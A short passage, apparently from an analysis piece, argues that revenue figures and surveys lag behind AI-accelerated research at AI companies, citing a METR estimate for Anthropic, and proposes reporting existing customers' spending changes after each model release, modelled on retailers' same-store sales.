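Neither series would have shown that AI was doing a growing share of the research. METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had probably doubled by October 2026, but the company's sales growth had just fallen by two-thirds. Faster research can raise revenue only after the company has trained a better model, released it and found customers for it, and by then competition, prices and chip supply may have changed too. The surveys lag even further behind, and answers to a yes-or-no question might never reflect the change.

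Retailers report sales separately for shops that have been open for at least a year. AI companies could make revenue more informative in a similar way, by reporting how much existing customers' spending changed in the three months after each new model, with prices held constant. This would remove most of the growth from new customers and show whether existing customers were using AI for more work. OpenAI may already have such figures, since insiders blamed its flat autumn revenue on customers who had not increased their spending.
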